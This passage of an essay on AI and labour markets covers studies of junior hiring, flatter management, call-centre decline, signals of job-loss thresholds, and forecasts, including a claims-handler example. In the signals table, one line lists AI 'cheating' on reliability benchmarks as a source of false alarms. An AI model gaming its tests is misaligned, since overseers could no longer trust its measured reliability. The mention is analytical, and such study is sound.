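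The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and agents were rare. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do later, and that some of the decline might reverse if those expectations were too high. Adopters may also have differed from other firms in ways that affected junior hiring after the pandemic. Greater sensitivity to interest rates is one possible difference, but the researchers found no sign of it in junior jobs at adopters.

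Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) reach a different conclusion for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release, both on workers' earnings and on total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

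In Denmark, young people's employment also fell in several exposed occupations, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Early-career workers' share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points overall. The estimates for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.33 points. Since 43% of workplaces did so, chatbot use there could account for at most 0.14 points, or less than a quarter of the overall fall.

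Part of the disagreement probably comes from what counts as adoption. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot takes much less commitment than hiring someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. Even at Danish workplaces that combined encouragement with training and a company chatbot, only 28% of workers used chatbots daily. The Danish comparison would also miss an effect that was the same everywhere, such as all employers putting off hiring because they expected AI to improve.

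Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such general effects are small, partly because 99.5% of workers who don't use chatbots say AI has not changed their earnings. This is reasonable evidence about people in work, but the survey could not include people whom employers decided not to hire.

| Study | Sample | Period | Measure of AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borri and colleagues | 1,784 listed US companies | January 2022 to July 2026 | How share prices move with the use of agents | 4.73% lower posting growth in six months per standard deviation |
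| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million US employees | January 2021 to June 2026 | Exposure of each occupation | 19% gap for workers aged 22 to 25 |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | 65 million US workers | 2015 to early 2025 | Advertisements for AI integrators | About 9% fewer junior jobs at adopters after six quarters |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers | Up to December 2024 | Employers' encouragement of chatbots | No effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% |

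The Danish data end before agents came into wide use, and the résumé data end soon afterwards. Only the posting and payroll studies can provide much evidence about agents, and neither directly measures which firms use them.

### Managers, coordinators and layers of management

If people keep their jobs because AI coordinates badly, employment should hold up best in jobs that involve a lot of coordination. The results for senior staff fit this prediction. Experienced workers' employment could hold up only because firms find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, but that can't explain why postings for new senior staff held up too. Those postings suggest that employers still want experienced people.

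Employers may want experienced workers for reasons other than coordination. A senior engineer, for example, might spend most of the day on difficult technical problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasise tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and AI has more difficulty learning from text. Coordination involves a lot of tacit knowledge, but so does other work, such as surgery and sales.

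After the release of Claude Code 2.0, job postings grew 2.27% less per standard deviation of exposure in management, business, science and arts occupations, and 2.67% less in sales and office occupations. These groups are too broad to show what happened to coordination jobs. The first includes scientists and designers as well as managers, and neither separates out project managers or administrative coordinators.

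Of the Danish occupations studied, office clerks are probably the closest to administrative coordinators. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on clerks' earnings or employment. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have recently moved into clerical work, perhaps because the tools helped them with tasks they had not yet learned.

Chatbots also created coordination work. About 17% of users at Danish workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on new tasks because of chatbots. Of the new tasks related to AI, 35% involved checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had extra work, such as teachers who had to look for AI-written homework. Much of this work might disappear if AI became more reliable, but so far AI has both increased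 and reduced the need for coordination.

Firms may need fewer layers of managers, however. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) used the online résumés of 7 million employees to map the hierarchies of more than 3,100 US public companies, which have ten layers on average. It found that companies flattened their hierarchies after adopting AI. This is what one would expect if coordination became easier, but the trend is much older than today's AI. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) documented fewer levels between chief executives and division heads, and more managers reporting directly to the chief executive.

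A firm can remove a layer of management without cutting many managers. Suppose 1,000 workers report to 100 supervisors, who report to ten middle managers and one chief executive. If the supervisors report directly to the chief executive instead, the firm loses one layer but only 9% of its 111 managers. If each supervisor also takes on 32 workers instead of ten, the firm still loses only one layer but needs just 33 managers, a fall of 70%. In the firms that Rajan and Wulf studied, division managers who moved closer to the top were paid more.

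New firms can start with fewer people rather than cut staff later. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) describes research in which start-ups' growth became less closely tied to the size of their payroll. Venture capitalists invested smaller amounts in more companies, and younger employees at start-ups exposed to generative AI lost out. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, described the result as "not more jobs, but more firms". This is a step towards the AI-only firms in the model by Imas and colleagues, but these start-ups still employ people, and the research does not show them taking customers from larger employers.

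### Is any decline abrupt yet?

Customer service, writing and programming are among the fields where employment is most likely to fall abruptly, because workers do much of the job on a computer and AI has been able to do parts of it for several years. Customer service has the clearest employment figures. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries. Moving call centres abroad can't explain the worldwide decline, since those jobs would still be counted in the total, but self-service websites and weaker demand might explain part of it.

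In US customer service, SIEPR reports, employment has fallen among the youngest workers but stayed fairly stable or grown among older ones. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the call centre workers who leave their jobs find other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. AI can do many of the tasks in those jobs too, so this option may not last.

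Demand for freelance work fell much faster at first. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025) that postings for writing and coding jobs on a large freelance platform fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to jobs that needed more manual skills. The remaining projects were more complex and paid better. Clients can simply stop posting projects, without having to dismiss anyone.

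None of these groups has fallen close to 10% of its peak, so none has a 90–10 time yet. The table shows how long each group would take to fall from 90% to 10% if it kept declining at its average rate so far.

| Group | Fall | Time taken | Average fall per year | 90–10 time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre workers worldwide | 5.3% | Almost 3 years | 2% | About 110 years |
| US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | 11% | 3.6 years | 3% | About 68 years |
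| The same workers, relative to less exposed occupations | 19% | 3.6 years | 6% | About 37 years |
| Junior staff at US firms adopting AI, relative to other firms | 9% | 1.5 years | 6% | About 35 years |
| Freelance writing and coding projects, relative to manual work | 21% | 8 months | 30% | About 6 years |

So far, employment has not fallen abruptly. Every decline has been slower than the 10% a year that an employer could achieve through ordinary turnover. Employment has also changed much more slowly than AI capabilities, which improved enormously over the same period. The slow pace of job loss may not continue, because losses that depend on thresholds can start slowly and then speed up.

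Freelance projects are the only case that fell faster than 10% a year, and they measure new orders rather than employment. A freelancer who loses some projects on one platform may find others elsewhere. The initial drop also lasted only eight months, and it doesn't show that demand kept falling at the same rate. Nor was it abrupt in the sense used here, since ChatGPT gave clients a large new capability almost overnight and demand took months to respond.

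## Which signals would show a threshold approaching

Employment is a late signal of abrupt job loss. In the mechanisms described so far, AI first becomes more reliable, then workplaces check it less or competitors undercut them, and jobs disappear last. Early warning therefore has to come from tests of AI agents, from how people use them at work, and from pay and prices. Public data are best on the tests and worst on competition between firms.

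### Testing whether agents coordinate better

Imas and colleagues propose that benchmarks should measure how output grows with the number of identical AI copies when computing power per copy is held fixed. Suppose one agent completes 10 pieces of work a day and ten agents complete 40, a scaling exponent of about 0.6. If a new model completes 20 alone and 80 in a team of ten, its individual competence has doubled but its coordination hasn't changed. If it completes 10 alone and 63 in a team of ten, the exponent has risen to 0.8, although a test of one agent would show no progress.

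AI-only firms can become cheaper than firms of people while the exponent is still below 1, so no particular exponent marks the threshold. Testers would also need to compare the cost of an acceptable result from a team of agents with the cost of one from people.

The gap between models' scores on self-contained tasks and on multi-step workflows is easier to find but harder to interpret. Imas and colleagues cite tests by Mercor in which models scored 67% on single professional tasks and 24% on multi-step workflows. If each step independently had a 67% chance of success, a workflow of three or four steps would succeed 20% to 30% of the time. Compounding failures could therefore explain the gap without any special difficulty with coordination. The gap could also close quickly, since raising each step's success rate to 95% would raise a four-step workflow's from 20% to 81%.

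Measuring high reliability takes many trials. An agent needs about 300 successes in a row before a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. This is one reason readers can learn so little from published scores about work that nobody checks.

### Watching checks, spending and pay

In a workplace, the most direct signal is the number of steps AI completes between human checks. The time people spend checking is another. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week, so staff built tools to monitor the agents instead. If checking time there fell while error rates held steady, checking would be becoming less of a bottleneck, but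 if error rates rose, people might just have stopped reading the output.

Imas and colleagues also want data on each firm's AI spending and payroll, and would count rented AI copies as part of the firm's size. The ratio of AI spending to payroll can be low even when AI has replaced much of a firm's labor. At the prices used earlier, $20 of computing replaces $1,600 of wages, so a firm that halved a $10 million payroll this way would spend $62,500 on AI, or 1.25% of its remaining payroll.

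The pay of coordinators is a more ambiguous signal. In a version of their model with one type of worker who can do every task, Imas and colleagues show that people lose all the jobs when:

best relative task productivity + (human coordination − AI coordination) × ln(1 + m) ≤ w/r

The first term compares people with AI at the task where people do relatively best. In the formula, m is the size of an AI-only firm, w is the lowest wage people accept, and r is the cost of an AI copy. As AI coordinates better, the gap in brackets shrinks but firms grow, so coordinators' pay can rise before it falls. A rising premium for coordinators therefore doesn't rule out an approaching threshold.

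In one example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, people score 0.95 at coordination, and w/r is 0.6. By the formula, the last human job disappears when AI's coordination score reaches about 0.88, because people's remaining advantage at coordination is then too small to justify their wage.

Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. Edlich and Slok (2026) offer some support in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline was concentrated among low-paid workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so part of it may be a return to normal. Borri and colleagues found no fall in advertised pay at companies more exposed to agents. Falling wages are a plausible early signal, but there is still only weak evidence that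 wages fall before employment does.

In markets, the clearest signal would be AI-only firms taking customers from firms that employ people. A substitute is data on AI-native firms, which build their work around AI from the start. Imas and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning in which AI-native start-ups employed 25% fewer people than comparable start-ups. Those start-ups were still far from having no employees, and headcount doesn't measure market share.

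The warning times in the table are rough judgements of the time between a clear change in the signal and heavy job losses in an occupation.

| Signal | Gradual change predicts | Abrupt change predicts | Who publishes it, and how often | Likely warning | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output gained by adding agents, at fixed computing per agent | Teams improve at one kind of work after another | Teams improve at many kinds of work within one or two model releases | Nobody regularly; researchers run occasional tests | 1–3 years | Gains only on work that splits into separate parts |
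| Gap between self-contained and multi-step scores | The gap closes slowly | Multi-step scores catch up quickly after a long lag | Benchmark makers such as Mercor, irregularly | 1–3 years | Developers trained the model on similar tasks |
| Success at high reliability | Reliable task length grows over many years | It goes from minutes to days within a year or two | METR, for major models, at 50% and 80% success but not 99% | 1–2 years | Cheating, or tasks much tidier than real work |
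| Length of unchecked chains | Workplaces drop checks years apart | Many employers drop checks within months | Anthropic, every few months, through rough proxies | 6–18 months | People delegate more low-stakes work |
| Time spent checking | Falls slowly, or rises as AI produces more | Falls sharply while error rates hold steady | Nobody regularly; companies release case studies | 6–12 months | Overloaded staff stop reading |
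| AI spending relative to payroll | Rises a little at most firms | Jumps at a few firms as their payrolls collapse | No public series covers both | Under a year | AI prices rise, or firms buy AI and barely use it |
| Coordinators' pay premium | Drifts up or down over many years | Rises as firms grow, then falls | Bureau of Labor Statistics, yearly, as pay by occupation | Up to 2 years | Firms cut junior managers, which raises average pay |
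| Market share of AI-only or AI-native firms | Grows over a decade while older firms adapt | Grows within a year or two, with steep price cuts | Nobody regularly; researchers study start-ups | 6–24 months | Investors subsidise low prices |

A single signal is weak evidence that a threshold is approaching. Better test scores followed by fewer checks and then lower prices would be much stronger evidence, because the mechanisms would produce these changes in that order. Layoffs without the earlier changes would suggest that employers were acting on expectations or cutting costs for other reasons.

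### Who is monitoring these signals

The Anthropic Economic Index comes closest to measuring unchecked work. Anthropic (2026) now samples conversations with Claude every day and releases monthly figures in batches. A classifier scores, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. The median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. But the number of prompts doesn't show whether anyone read the result before using it.

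The index also tracks how often Claude succeeds, one of five recurring measures that Anthropic describes as leading indicators of economic effects. If autonomy and success rose together for the same tasks, longer chains of work without human checks would become more likely. If only autonomy rose, users might just be taking more risks.

In a linked survey, about 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own today and in 12 months. More than a third expect it to be able to do most or nearly all of them within the year. The respondents are unrepresentative, since about 30% work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. Those who use Claude in the most automated way are the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

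Workers' fears are also a poor guide. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker estimated a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. But job postings and layoffs in exposed occupations showed no statistically significant response to the spread of AI.

Official statistics cover far more people but fewer of the signals. The Census Bureau asks firms about their use of AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The responses track adoption quickly but don't show how much work goes unchecked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a table comparing occupations' exposure to AI, but cautions that the underlying data do not directly measure whether workers in an occupation used AI on the job.

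Brookings notes that the monthly household survey is too small to follow narrow groups closely. Suppose such a survey reaches 50,000 workers, and one in 500 is a claims handler. The sample would contain about 100 handlers, and the estimate of their total number would have a margin of error of around 20%, so a 10% fall in that number could go unnoticed.

The bureau's annual survey of employers, the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, is much larger but slower. A fall that began in June 2027 would first enter the count for May 2028, which would normally be published in spring 2029. Each count also draws on three years of employers' answers, which smooths out sudden changes. In the earlier fast case, job losses grew from 2% to 10% in nine months, so most of that warning period would be over before the figures came out.

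In a policy paper, Anthropic argues that governments need faster and more detailed data, and that AI developers and other firms should have to report how they deploy AI and what happens to their workforces. These reports would fill the largest gap in the data, since employers already know what they spend on payroll and AI. They would be even more useful if they broke the figures down by occupation and counted the work that people no longer check.

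### Why the warning could fail

Output can stay flat until a workflow is almost fully automated. *Workflows and Automation* predicts this when workers keep doing automatable tasks for practice, and Demirer and colleagues predict it when AI isn't yet reliable enough for longer chains of steps. An insurer whose AI agents can handle two of ten steps and one whose agents can handle nine might both report no savings. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask which steps still need a person and why.

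Average employment figures can hide abrupt job losses at individual employers. Suppose 5% of equally large insurers each automate 80% of their claims-handling jobs in a year, while the other 95% hire 3% more claims handlers. Total employment of claims handlers falls by only about 1%, the same as if every insurer had cut about 1% of these jobs. Data on how employment changes vary between employers would distinguish the two cases. Imas and colleagues recommend panels that link workers to their employers, partly to show which kinds of worker move to which kinds of firm as AI improves.

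A small improvement near a threshold can also eliminate more jobs than a large one far from it. On the path with sudden job loss in the model by Imas and colleagues, raising AI's coordination from 0.60 to 0.80 increases output per copy by 43% and lowers the specialists' pay from 1.61 to 1.13, but nobody loses a job. Raising coordination from 0.84 to 0.86 increases output per copy by only 5% but eliminates all twelve specialist jobs.

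A benchmark could easily miss the second improvement. If an agent succeeds on half of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, while a 5% improvement would raise its score by only two and a half points. Monitoring therefore has to estimate both how fast AI is improving and how far it is from cost parity in a given occupation. The large early fall in pay is the better warning in this example, if real wages respond as freely as they do in the model.

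### What forecasters expect

Forecasts give some idea of how likely informed people think rapid job loss is. In Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, members of a forecasting community predict the "percent change in people employed as [occupation] in the US" relative to 2025. The table shows their combined forecasts on 5 December 2026.

| Group | Year | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
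|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US employment | 2030 | 42 | −6.2% | −0.9% | +3.2% |
| All US employment | 2035 | 61 | −11.3% | −2.2% | +4.5% |
| Software developers | 2030 | 45 | −21.9% | −6.7% | +5.3% |
| Software developers | 2035 | 61 | −31.8% | −10.4% | +4.9% |
| General managers | 2030 | 40 | −14.1% | −3.2% | +5.1% |
| General managers | 2035 | 54 | −18.0% | −4.6% | +8.0% |

A decline of 10% a year from 2025 would leave 65% fewer software developers by 2035. The forecast's lower quartile is −31.8%, so the chance of a fall that large is below one in four. If forecasters assume that AI benchmarks stagnate, their median for total employment in 2030 is +0.9% instead of −0.9%, so they expect AI progress to have a fairly small effect by then.

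One forecaster whom Metaculus quotes expects new AI-first companies to take several years to displace older ones. The forecaster notes that the number of photographic process workers only halved between 2010 and 2015, even though their technology was almost obsolete. But that is a decline of about 13% a year, faster than the decline among New York's elevator operators, so a change that takes several years can still be abrupt for an occupation.

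*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI experts, members of the public and forecasters with strong track records, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, while matching today's workers on cost and reliability. The scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely it is used. Economists gave it an average probability of 14%, but they answered before the leading models of late 2026 appeared.

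The survey asked about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the decline, or around 10 million jobs. That decline is slow on average, but HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports a 2030 range for the same scenario, from 54.7% at the 10th percentile to 62.3% at the 90th. A fall to 54.7% by 2030 would be an abrupt change for the whole economy.

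Labor force participation is also a poor measure of sudden job loss, because people who lose their jobs and look for new ones still count as participants. The experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. Better data on workplaces and markets should therefore narrow the disagreement more than another capability benchmark would.

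Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario implies faster losses. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that, in this scenario, unemployment is near 12% by 2030 and white-collar employment is down by more than 20%. A 20% fall over four years averages about 5% a year, though some occupations would shrink much faster. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic does not say which of its scenarios is more likely.

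Forecasters see little sign of abrupt job loss in the near term. A panel surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expected US unemployment to rise from 4.29% in July 2026 to 4.38% in June 2027. The most optimistic quarter expected it to fall towards 4%, and the most pessimistic expected about 4.7%. A small occupation could collapse without moving the national rate, so these forecasts are weak evidence about any one occupation.

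### Claims handlers over the next year

Insurance claims handlers are a good occupation to watch because they work mostly on computers and cheaper handling wouldn't create many more claims. Suppose abrupt loss means that the number of US handlers halves within some three-year period before 2033, a fall of about 21% a year. As a starting point, suppose the probability of this is 10%.

The table updates that probability with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how many times more likely a reading is if abrupt job loss is coming than if it isn't. All the percentages are illustrative guesses.

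| Reading by December 2027 | Chance of seeing it if abrupt loss is coming | Chance otherwise | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several large insurers let agents settle most routine claims, and people audit only a sample | 60% | 15% | 31% |
| Handlers' time per claim falls by more than half at insurers that use agents, with no rise in errors | 50% | 15% | 27% |
| Starting pay for handlers falls 5% relative to similar office jobs | 40% | 20% | 18% |
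| An insurer with very few staff cuts prices and gains customers quickly | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| None of these | 20% | 60% | 4% |

An insurer that audits only a sample of claims will also need less time per claim, so seeing both signals should raise the probability only a little more than seeing one. Falling pay counts for less because a weak job market could also cause it.

Other signals would suggest that a threshold is less likely. Agents might settle routine claims well but leave so many disputes and exceptions that handlers' total hours hardly fall. A new law might require a person to examine every refused claim in full. Insurers might also adopt agents but keep hiring trainees at the usual rate, which would suggest they do not expect to need far fewer handlers soon.

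The number of claims handlers employed would be one of the least useful signals, because storms and wildfires can change the number of claims sharply from one year to the next. Employment could fall in a quiet hurricane season without any automation, while a bad season could hide automation's effect. Handlers' hours per claim, broken down by type of claim and by insurer, would avoid most of that problem. Insurers have the records to calculate this, and state regulators could ask for them.
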